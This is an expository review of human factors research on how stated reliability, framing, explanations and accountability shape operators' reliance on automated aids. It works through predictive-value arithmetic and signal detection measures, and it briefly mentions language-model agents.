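# How instructions and incentives shape people's reliance on automated systems, including language-model agents

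## Trust, reliance and how they are measured

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and automation has long been one of its subjects. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation broadly as any technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or runs a process. The definition covers an autopilot, a collision alarm in a car, a program that marks suspicious luggage on an X-ray screen, and a language-model agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The person who uses or supervises such a system is its operator.

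Automated systems are useful but make enough mistakes to need monitoring, so an operator must decide, sometimes many times an hour, whether to act on a system's output or check it first. Reliance means acting on a system's output or actions, including the absence of an alert, without checking independently. For decades, researchers have run experiments that keep the system the same but change what operators are told about it, who is accountable for mistakes, or how correct decisions are rewarded. Changing only the description of the system is called framing. The practical question is whether such changes help people judge when to rely on automation, or only make them rely on it more or less overall.

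### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), supplied the usual names for these failures. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator follows a system when it is wrong or fails to monitor it. Disuse is neglect, in which the operator ignores or switches off a system that would have helped. They added abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.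 Instructing the operator may therefore not fix the problem, since the fault may lie in the design.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, read the research of the time as showing that operators often underuse some aids and rely too heavily on others. If so, a message that simply raises or lowers reliance will tend to reduce one problem while worsening the other.

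### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Other writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

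Trust guides people's reliance on automation but does not determine it. A pilot may trust the autopilot because she believes it holds altitude well, and intend to use it, but fly by hand because a sudden problem leaves her no time to engage it. Workload can keep operators from relying on a system they trust, as can confidence in their own skill or the effort of setting the system up when the gain is small. Lee and See argue that trust matters most in guiding reliance when the automation is too complex for the operator to understand completely and no written procedure covers the situation.

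They sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance information concerns what the system does, such as its record of correct alerts. Process information concerns how it works, and purpose information concerns why its designers built it. An operator may get any of this from experience, a manual, a supervisor or gossip, so a message can change an operator's trust in a system they have never used. People also infer one kind of information from another. For example, a sentence about the designer's intentions can lead an operator to expect a level of performance that nobody has claimed.

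The aim is good calibration, the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish it from two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and an operator's trust rating falls only from 6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, resolution is poor, whatever the average rating. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high specificity might trust lane-keeping on a dry motorway and doubt it in snow. A single accuracy figure can improve calibration on average, but it doesn't help the driver judge which conditions warrant more trust.

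### Why a questionnaire cannot stand in for behaviour

Researchers commonly measure trust by having operators work with a system for a while and then rate statements about how dependable it seems. This method is easy to use, but the ratings don't reliably predict what people do.

People's trust in automation is a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the published correlations between trust and dependence, meaning the behaviour of relying on automation, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. An earlier dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), lists the system's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience as contributors to dependence alongside trust, at least where the automation is always present.

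Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) scored people on a complacency scale, a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and measured how many of a system's failures they detected. When the system's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the failures, while those with low scores, who might be expected to be more watchful, detected 18.7%. The scale measures a general disposition rather than trust in the particular system, so this is not a clean test of the link between trust and reliance. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

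Raising everyone's trust might raise everyone's reliance even if trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across people. But given the weak correlation, an experimenter who changes a message and finds higher trust ratings cannot conclude that reliance also rose. Reliance can also change when trust does not. For example, a bonus for accuracy could make operators check more often without changing their opinion of the system. Evidence about reliance has to come from behavior, such as how often operators act on an alert, whether they open the underlying data before accepting a recommendation, and how many failures they catch.

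### Complacency and automation bias

Even an operator with a realistic view of a system may fail to monitor it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed complacency and automation bias, two failures that researchers had mostly studied separately, and argued that attention is central to both.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias is using a system's output in place of one's own search for information. It leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and to commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. Some commission errors occur because the operator does not look at that evidence,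 but others seem to occur because the operator looks at it without taking it in. An instruction to "always check the readings" does little to prevent the second kind, since these operators already look at the readings.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Instructions may still reduce it.

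Attention is limited, so rarely checking a system that rarely fails may be sensible. Calling an operator complacent therefore requires a standard for how often she should have checked, which depends on how often the system fails, how serious a missed failure would be, and what else she had to do.

### What "90% reliable" leaves out

Many automated aids give a binary answer: they raise an alert or they stay silent. Meyer (2004) pointed out that an operator responds to the two in different ways. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert or gives a recommendation. Reliance on silence is not checking when a warning system raises no alert. (Meyer called this simply "reliance", and much of the literature follows him; the longer name keeps it apart from reliance in the general sense.)

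The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, determines whether compliance is justified. The negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, does the same for reliance on silence. These two values can differ widely from each other and from overall accuracy.

Suppose that 5% of cases contain an event, and that an aid catches 90% of events and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 contain an event and 950 do not.

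| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Silence | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in 45 + 855 = 900 cases, or 90%. Its predictive values follow from the rows of the table, or equivalently from Bayes' theorem:

- positive predictive value = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%
- negative predictive value = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.855 / 0.860 ≈ 99.4%

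So about two alerts in three are false, while silence is wrong only about once in 172 cases. This is because events are rare. The aid gives false alerts in 10% of the 950 cases without an event, which makes 95, and correct alerts in 90% of the 50 cases with one, which makes 45. The headline figure would describe alerts and silence equally well only if events made up half of all cases, since both predictive values would then be 90%.

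The figure "90% reliable" does not show what kind of aid it describes. If 50 of 1,000 cases contain an event, an aid that misses all 50 and raises 50 false alarms is right in 900 cases, or 90%. An aid that never sounds an alarm is right in 950, or 95%.

An operator who thinks "90% reliable" means that nine in ten alerts are real will comply far too readily, and may then feel cheated when most alerts turn out to be false. Ignoring the alerts would also be a mistake, because an alert raises the probability of an event from 5% to 32%. Whether 32% is high enough to act on depends on the consequences of errors and the effort of checking, so an operator can't decide from the accuracy figure alone.

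Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) observed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They often attribute these alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, or how often the event occurs, when deciding how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses.

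### Telling good advice from bad

If a warning about an aid's mistakes leads operators to accept less of its advice, whether the warning helped depends on which advice they stopped accepting. An experiment can show this only if the aid is sometimes wrong, because a person who follows it blindly and a person who judges every case well behave identically when it is right. To tell them apart, the experiment must also give participants some evidence besides the aid's output, so that they can catch its mistakes, and include enough trials where the aid is wrong. With only one such trial per participant, each person's measured overreliance can only be 0% or 100%, and only the group average carries much information.

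Right and wrong trials together allow the experimenter to separate sensitivity from response bias, two quantities from signal detection theory. Applied to advice, sensitivity is how well a person tells good advice from bad, and response bias is how ready the person is to accept advice of any kind. If *H* is the proportion of correct advice that a person follows and *F* the proportion of wrong advice, then

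- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative *c* means a leaning towards acceptance, a positive one a leaning towards rejection.

In a hypothetical experiment, each person completes 100 trials, and the aid is right on 80 and wrong on 20. One group gets no message, a second reads a warning that the aid makes mistakes, and a third learns how to recognise when it is likely to fail. Rejecting the aid's advice leads to a correct decision if the advice is wrong and to an error if it is right.

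| Group | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | *d′* | *c* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82 |
| General warning | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 1.28 | +0.64 | 58 |
| Learns where the aid fails | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 2.56 | 0 | 90 |

The general warning reduced overreliance as much as the lesson in recognising failures did, cutting the wrong advice that people followed from ten cases to two. But the warned group was no better than before at telling good advice from bad. It was more reluctant to follow any advice, and it made 24 more errors per hundred trials than the people who read nothing. The warning and the lesson look equally effective if an experiment reports only how often participants reject wrong advice.

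### An experiment on alerts and silences

If people weighed alerts and silences by how likely each was to be correct, compliance would depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance on silence only on the negative predictive value. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) with sixty students at Ben-Gurion University. Each student saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds at a time and had to say whether each grid contained a 3, as if screening luggage for a threat. In some blocks of trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared first. Half of the grids contained a 3, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

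The experimenters measured compliance and reliance on silence as shifts in response bias, compared with blocks that had no cues. Compliance was how much a red cue lowered a student's threshold for declaring a threat, and reliance on silence was how much a green cue raised it. For two groups, the experimenters kept red cues correct 90% of the time and made green cues correct either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other two, they fixed the accuracy of green cues at 90% and varied that of red cues between the same two levels.

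Students' compliance with red cues did not differ detectably between the groups with poor and good green cues, which is consistent with the arithmetic. But their reliance on green cues did not follow the arithmetic, because inaccurate red cues lowered their confidence in the green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, students gave the green ones no weight, although 90% of the green ones were correct. They began to use the green cues when 95% of the red ones were correct.

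Wiczorek and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same asymmetry, in which false alarms lowered both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, while misses lowered only reliance. Those studies used aids that made just one type of error, so the newer result extends the pattern to aids that make both. However, each comparison in the newer study included only 30 people, so its failure to find an effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the effect it found on reliance. The cause of the asymmetry is also unclear. Feedback in the newer study made false alarms and misses equally visible, which counts against the popular explanation that people notice false alarms more. Perhaps people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so rely less on silence when the system shows any weakness.

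On average, students would have achieved higher sensitivity (*d′*) by ignoring the image and always following the cue. In the groups where one colour of cue was correct only 75% of the time, students working with both the image and the cue reached a *d′* of 1.64 in the first aided block and 1.46 in the second, while the cue alone would have scored 1.93. Students with the better cues reached 2.05 and 2.39, against 3.03 for the cue alone. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes the same tendency to disregard the advice of imperfect aids even when it might help. A general warning to be sceptical of the cues would probably have lowered these students' scores further.

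### The kinds of message

Experimenters have tried five kinds of message, which affect different steps between what operators believe and what they do. A description of the system affects their beliefs about it. It may give a stated reliability, which is the accuracy figure operators hear and may differ from the true one, or only a product name that suggests what the system can do. A statement of responsibility tells operators that they will answer for the outcome or have to justify their decisions. This changes the consequences of an error for them without describing the system's abilities. A payment also changes those consequences, by rewarding correct decisions or charging for wrong ones.

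These differences matter because people misuse and disuse automation for different reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on the choice between automated and manual control, distinguishes operators who do not realise they have an alternative from those who misjudge the value of each alternative. An accuracy figure may help operators who misjudge the aid, but it is of little use to those who have not noticed that they can check it.

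Training can convey the same facts as a description, but it can also let operators practise with the system and watch it fail, giving them a chance to learn when it fails as well as how often. A default setting applies unless the operator changes it. For example, it determines whether a system starts switched on, or whether an agent must ask its user for approval, through a permission prompt, before it takes an action. A default changes the effort that checking takes, and can shift reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the system or their trust ratings.

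## Telling operators how reliable an aid is

The simplest way to describe an automated aid to an operator is to say how often it is right. That figure may be wrong because the manufacturer tested the aid on easier cases than the operator will meet, or because a manager understated its accuracy, hoping to keep people alert. Experimenters can study the effect of such errors by telling participants one accuracy figure and building the aid to have a different one.

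### Overstated and understated reliability

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people an aid that was correct 75% of the time. They told one group it was 90% reliable, a second group 75% and a third 60%. Everyone used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another. The experimenters measured how reliable people expected the aid to be beforehand, how reliable they thought it was during use, and their compliance with the aid, reliance on its silence and task performance.

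Participants' expectations at first matched the reliability figures they had heard. After the first day, experience had brought the estimates of people who had heard 90%, an overstatement, close to the aid's true reliability. People who had heard 60%, an understatement, kept rating the aid below its true reliability until the end, even in the four-day experiment.

However, the groups barely differed in how they used the aid. Whatever figure people were first given, their use mostly stayed level or rose with experience, so the low figure had a lasting effect only on ratings. This evidence suggests that a manager who understates an aid's accuracy to keep operators alert would lower their opinion of the aid without getting them to check it more. The misstatements were moderate, at 15 percentage points either way, and a larger one might have affected behaviour more.

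It is odd that people who thought so little of the aid kept using it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experimental paper on aid reliability and task difficulty, cites an estimate that aids below roughly 70–75% reliability can leave people doing worse than they would without one. An aid that was right 60% of the time would fall well below that range. But according to the same paper, people often rely on flawed aids to save their attention for other work, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers' participants had a second task. How much they used the aid may have depended far more on their workload than on how accurate they believed it was.

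### Reputation in place of a figure

People often have no accuracy figure for a new system, only a brochure or a colleague's remark. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a report on research for the tractor maker Deere & Company, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) tested how such a description affects expectations and then behaviour.

In their first study, 53 students estimated how often automated systems in general work as intended. The two groups gave similar averages, 90% and 87%. An experimenter then read out either a flattering or an unflattering description of an automated warehouse system. The descriptions differed in the company's history, the technology, the amount of testing and the expected performance. Students who heard the flattering description expected the system to work 95% of the time on average, and those who heard the unflattering one expected 72%. The second group's estimates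 also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 20 points against 4. These students evidently understood that the system was worse than most but had to guess how much worse.

The second study measured behaviour. Students supervised a simulated tractor with a collision alarm that was right in 90% of 120 events, while using the arrow keys to keep a moving square inside a box. They could hold down the space bar to see the field ahead, but could not steer the square while doing so. In half an hour, students told that the alarm was an industry-proven product looked at the field about twice on average, while those told it was a prototype looked 31 times.

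The difference is very large, but it comes from only ten people. A simulator fault destroyed the data of seven participants, and the experimenters dropped two more as outliers because they checked far more often than the rest. One of those two had heard the flattering description, and including that person would have made the group's average of two checks much higher. Mayer and colleagues present the study as preliminary.

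Their third study is much better evidence. Sixty younger and sixty older adults played the manager of a warehouse, matching barcode-like patterns on incoming packages while an automated aid signalled when a truck was full. They could check the truck themselves, but doing so hid the packages. The unflattering description presented the aid as an untested first prototype that would perform poorly. The flattering description presented it as a well-proven system that would make no errors. Both descriptions were false, since the aid was 90% reliable for the first hour.

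During the first twenty minutes, younger adults who had heard the flattering description depended on the aid 58% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had heard the unflattering one. This measure combines compliance with the aid and reliance on its silence. Older adults depended on the aid more overall, but their dependence differed by only about 5 points between the two descriptions, which could easily be chance.

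Mayer and colleagues concluded that such effects survive the aid's early errors, then disappear with experience as people start to be guided by the mistakes they see. The results for younger adults are less decisive. In the second twenty minutes, those who had heard the flattering description complied with 62% of alerts, against 47% for those who had heard the unflattering one. In the third twenty minutes, the rates were 58% and 48%. Neither gap was statistically significant, but with twenty people in each group and large differences between individuals, a gap would have had to reach about 20 points to be significant. The effect had probably shrunk, but it is hard to conclude that it had disappeared.

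These results are consistent with those of Barg-Walkow and Rogers if a description affects how people use an aid for roughly the first half-hour but matters little over several days. The results may also differ because the studies used different kinds of message. Operators can infer something about who made an aid and how from the words "untested prototype", but not from a percentage alone.

Mayer and colleagues gave a third group instructions copied from those commonly used in automation experiments, which said that the aid was very reliable but could make errors, and explained what false alarms and misses are. In the tractor study, this group expected the alarm to detect 77% of objects, closer to the 86% expected by people given a flattering description than to the 59% expected by those given an unflattering one. Yet they checked as often as people who thought they had a prototype. Younger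 adults given these instructions in the warehouse study behaved similarly, depending on the aid only 35% of the time. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people who know what an error looks like notice errors more readily and so underrate the aid. If so, the instructions in many automation experiments have lowered participants' reliance.

The effect of a label can also be short-lived. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) had people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid described as either an expert or a novice. The label made no difference when the aid was 90% reliable. When it was 70% reliable, people followed the "expert" more at first, but followed it less after seeing it fail. Warning people that an aid is imperfect may reduce that reaction. Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) found that pilots who knew their traffic display was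 imperfect reduced their reliance less after an error than pilots who had not been told about its flaws.

### How fast experience corrects an expectation

In an experiment at the University of Western Australia, students classified ships on a map with the help of automated advice. After each classification, they learned whether the advice had been right, then used a slider to estimate the probability that the next piece of advice would be correct. For the first 40 classifications, the advice was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For the next 80, it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody told the students about the change.

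Participants' estimates moved towards the new reliability but lagged behind it and, on average, did not fully reach it. The most recent outcomes strongly influenced these estimates. Participants formed their expectations from experience, not from a statement, so the experiment, which concerns only estimates, shows how quickly people revise a belief, whatever its source.

A simple model of this kind of learning is the delta rule. After each case, the person shifts the current estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what just happened:

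new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

Here the outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. Suppose *α* is 0.05 and someone believes an aid is 90% reliable when it is 75% reliable. The 15-point gap shrinks on average by 5% with each case. The estimate averages 84% after 10 cases, about 80% after 20, and about 77% after 40. A higher learning rate would close the gap sooner, but would also make the estimate drop more sharply after each error.

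A later analysis of three such experiments, with 240 students, found that a version with two learning rates fitted best. In this version, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly, and switches to the quick one when events differ sharply from what they expected. But individuals varied a good deal, and no single rule described them all.

Some of the delay is unavoidable. Someone who keeps a perfect tally of 20 cases from a 75% reliable aid will count 15 successes on average, but counts of 13 or 17 are also common, and 17 would make the aid look 85% reliable. Even an ideal observer needs many dozens of cases to tell 75% from 90% with confidence.

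The delta rule does not account for what Barg-Walkow and Rogers found. It corrects an estimate of 60% as quickly as one of 90%, because both start 15 points from the true reliability. Giving more weight to errors than to successes would lower estimates, which fits findings cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless. But this change would lower both groups' estimates, and they would still converge in the long run because the influence of the starting estimate fades with each update.

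For a difference to last four days, people must be interpreting the evidence in light of what they expected. Mayer and colleagues review studies in which people attend more to information that confirms an expectation. Errors are also more noticeable than successes. Someone who expects a poor aid sees each error as confirmation, while someone who expects an excellent one is surprised by it and has reason to change their opinion. This would explain why only the low figure had a lasting effect, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

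Experience can also create a false expectation of reliability. In an experiment by Chappell (1997), described by Mayer and colleagues, some participants spent a day using a version of a system that never failed. The next day everyone used a version that was 90% reliable, and the participants who had used the system before were less likely to notice its first failures than those who were new to it.

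All of this assumes that operators find out whether the aid was right, as the students at their maps did every time. An operator who does not check when a warning system is silent may never learn of the events it missed, and a few hundred uneventful hours will then look like a good record even if the system missed something. When feedback is this patchy, operators have to rely more on the stated reliability figure, so it matters more whether it is the right kind of figure.

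### Which figure helps

The arithmetic of predictive values shows that "90% reliable" can describe aids that behave very differently. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three ways of stating the accuracy of the same aid. Sixty students at the University of Michigan used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, a stand-in for controlling a swarm of drones. At the same time, they had to report any threat, meaning a person, in four photographs from the drones. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it identified a person and otherwise stayed silent. A threat was present in 30% of trials.

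One group learned the detector's overall accuracy. Another learned its two predictive values, one for alerts and one for silences. The last group learned its hit rate (the share of threats it detects) and its correct rejection rate (the share of harmless scenes on which it stays silent). The experimenters explained the figures, had each participant work out an example, and kept the numbers on the screen throughout. Everyone completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one.

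In this experiment, compliance meant reporting a threat after an alert without looking at the photographs, and reliance on silence meant neither looking nor reporting when there was no alert. The total score was the sum of the points from both tasks, with a maximum of 15 per trial. Each table cell lists the weaker detector's result first.

| What the group heard | Stated figures | Reliance on silence | Compliance | Total score |
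|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 32%; 58% | 10.58; 12.15 |
| Predictive values (alerts / silences) | 54% / 92%; 78% / 97% | 84%; 91% | 18%; 48% | 10.97; 12.22 |
| Hit rate / correct rejection rate | 87% / 69%; 93% / 89% | 38%; 60% | 33%; 55% | 9.93; 11.38 |

Telling people the predictive values most clearly affected how often they checked the detector's silences, especially with the weaker detector. Its silences were right 92% of the time, and people who knew this left most of them unchecked. People who knew only that it was 74% accurate overall checked about half. The experimenters found no reliable difference between the groups in compliance, trust ratings or how well they detected threats. People who knew the predictive values did better at the other task, keeping the circle on target, because checking fewer silences gave them more time for it.

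Participants had higher total scores when they were told the aid's overall accuracy or its predictive values than when they were told its hit and correct rejection rates, but scores did not differ clearly between the first two. The experiment therefore gives a strong reason to avoid hit rates and a weaker one to prefer predictive values to overall accuracy. Du and colleagues point out that the case for predictive values might be stronger at a lower base rate, because the aid would be silent most of the time and unnecessary checking would do more harm.

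Hit rates are hard for operators to use. An operator who hears an alert wants to know how likely a threat is, but a hit rate gives the chance of an alert when there is a threat. Converting one to the other takes Bayes' theorem and the base rate, which Du and colleagues did not tell participants. Hit rates might do less harm when given with the base rate, or as counts. For example, an operator could be told that 13 of every 24 alerts from the weaker detector are real, and would not need to calculate anything.

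Du and colleagues judge their participants by a debatable standard, that if 92% of a detector's silences are correct, the best operator leaves about 92% of them unchecked. The operator cannot tell which 8% are wrong, so checking is worthwhile either on every silent trial or on none. The weaker detector missed a threat in 2 of its 26 silent trials. Under the scoring rules, a check could earn at most 5 points on each of those two trials, or 0.4 points on average across all 26. Anyone who lost more than that per check by looking away from the tracking task should not have checked any silent trials.

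The same calculation makes the low compliance look more reasonable. Nearly half of the weaker detector's alerts were false, and a participant who reported a false alert scored nothing for detection on that trial. Checking could therefore gain up to 5 points for 11 alerts in 24, or up to 2.3 points per alert on average, less a small penalty for the delay. Du and colleagues think that participants checked alerts more than they should have, partly because they found the tracking dull. With the weaker detector, though, the checks may well have gained participants more points than they lost.

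Earlier studies of stated reliability may have disagreed because they disclosed different figures. Du and colleagues recount that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told participants in a simulated combat task the predictive value of an aid for telling friend from foe, and found that this improved trust and reliance. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people only that an aid's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", which amounted to a hit rate, and found no sign of a benefit compared with an earlier study that had disclosed nothing. A study by Fletcher and colleagues (2017) does not fit this explanation. It displayed the likelihood that a sonar return was a real target, the kind of figure that should help, but people became no better at telling targets from noise.

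### The same facts in different words

An aid can be described as succeeding in 75% of cases or as failing in 25%. This is attribute framing, in which the wording draws attention to either success or failure. Goal framing describes the consequences of using the aid or not using it. For example, a manual might say that operators who use the aid will catch more faults, or that those who don't will miss more. People tend to give more weight to losses than to equivalent gains, so one might expect operators to be more cautious when a description emphasizes failure.

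Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested attribute framing with 30 people in a driving simulator in Munich. The simulated car drove itself through fog towards a junction, reported whether it had detected an obstacle, and advised going straight on or braking. The participant then had seven seconds to choose. The advice was right on all drives for a third of the participants, on 75% for another third and on half for the rest. Before each of the 16 drives, a screen described the system's reliability in words. People with the 75% version read that it had either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "a relatively low chance of driving task failure".

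The wording had no significant effect on compliance, response time, success at the junction, trust or perceived reliability. Trust was slightly higher after the negative wording (3.56 against 3.47 on a five-point scale), the opposite of what the theory of losses predicts, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

However, the wording had little chance to matter in this experiment, because participants could see the junction and made the right choice on 98% of drives. They complied with 100%, 76% and 52% of the advice, almost exactly the proportions that were correct, as one would expect if they decided by looking at the road. Wording about the system's reliability might have more influence where the operator can't see the answer.

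The statistics were also unsuited to finding a small effect. Li and colleagues showed every participant both wordings, so they could have compared each person's trust under the two. Their analysis of trust instead treated the 480 drives as unrelated observations, so differences between people could have hidden a difference between wordings. The result is good evidence against a large effect of attribute framing in this task, but not against a small one. It does not apply to goal framing, because neither wording told participants what they would gain or lose by following the advice.

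Changing how a system's characteristics are described may affect reliance more than rewording how often it succeeds. *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance* (Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik, 2025) reports an online experiment with 592 people about an AI system for choosing electricity tariffs with changing prices. The experimenters kept the facts the same but described the system's autonomy (its capacity to act by itself) and its ability to learn in either positive or negative terms.

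A positive description of the system's ability to learn raised trust, but a positive description of its autonomy reduced reliance. Reading about its autonomy may have made people think about giving up control of their electricity bill, but the experiment does not establish why reliance fell.

Strunk and colleagues also report that trust fully mediated the relation between the learning description and reliance, meaning that no separate link remained once they accounted for trust. They did not find this mediation for the autonomy description. Because the experimenters randomly assigned the descriptions but not trust, the mediation result is weaker evidence of cause than the effects of the descriptions themselves. If a deployer, the company that builds a product on a language model or similar system, had tested these descriptions with only a trust questionnaire, it would have picked out the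 learning description but missed the drop in reliance that the autonomy description caused.

### Telling operators what an aid takes into account

A percentage shows an operator how often an aid is right, but not why it gives a particular piece of advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied instructions that explain an aid's advice. Seventy-two psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid another vessel, with a decision aid called Caskade that recommended turning left or right. Maritime collision regulations require the ship that must give way to pass behind the other, which in this task usually meant turning right, though turning left was sometimes safer.

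In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues with the same task, students followed 71% of the aid's recommendations, although 87% were correct. They distrusted the aid when its advice broke a rule they knew, and accepted only 63% of its advice to turn left, compared with 89% of its advice to turn right. When they rejected the aid and followed the regulations instead, they passed much closer to the other ship.

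Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid, Caskade, so that it weighed the collision regulations alongside safety and efficiency, meaning how little the ship had to leave its course. They also changed the instructions to tell students this before they began. Students knew that Caskade was reliable but imperfect, though not that it was right on 28 of the 32 trials that called for a turn. Compliance and performance were both higher than in the earlier experiment. Neither the false percentages used by Barg-Walkow and Rogers nor the rewording by Li and colleagues produced such a gain in performance.

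It is unclear how much of the increase in compliance the instructions caused. The aid's new formula favoured right turns, which students had been most willing to accept, so compliance could have risen without any explanation. The two sets of results also come from separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. To isolate the effect of the instructions, an experimenter would have to give everyone the new aid and explain it to only half of them.

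In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, half the participants saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation and half did not. Seeing it brought no benefit, although in principle it should help more than a single reliability figure because it shows operators which recommendations to doubt. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of people who used automated advice to manage uncrewed vehicles, likewise found that displaying the aid's confidence did not improve how accurately people used the aid, their decision times, their workload or their trust in it.

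The second of these papers compares its results with earlier research, and the comparison suggests one reason. Graded alarms, which distinguish a likely threat from a possible one, had helped people in experiments where they were also doing another task. People with nothing else to do can examine each recommendation, so they have less need to know how likely the aid is to be right. The same may be true of stated reliability in general. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the benefit of a better figure also came through the second task, because people could use it to judge when to look away.

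## Holding operators accountable

Telling operators a system's true accuracy may barely change their reliance on it if they expect no consequences from a mistake. Organisations therefore often tell operators that they will be held accountable for the result. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's decisions to someone else. It differs from responsibility, the duty to do the task, which a person can have without being asked for reasons. Organisations hope that people who expect to justify a decision will look at more of the evidence before making it.

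Research on human judgement gave some grounds for this hope. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews experiments from the 1980s in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people they would have to justify their opinions. Those people gave less weight to whatever they had heard first and reasoned in more complex ways. But some shifted their views when they expected to face someone who disagreed with them. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience. Operators usually do know their audience. If it is a manager who chose the system and likes it, following the system's advice may be the easiest decision to defend.

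### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes the simulated flight task the group used to study automation bias. In one experiment, eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol aligned with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

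The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters told students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always right, so students could have caught every failure by checking the relevant instrument.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce (omission errors), while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94% for both.

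The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses and those without it about 72. That gain of 11 outweighed a loss of about 6 on the 12 events where the aid failed, so students with the aid gave 89 correct responses in total, compared with 84 for those without it. Making students ignore the aid would have avoided the loss but also given up the gain. Accountability would have to make them check more while still using the aid.

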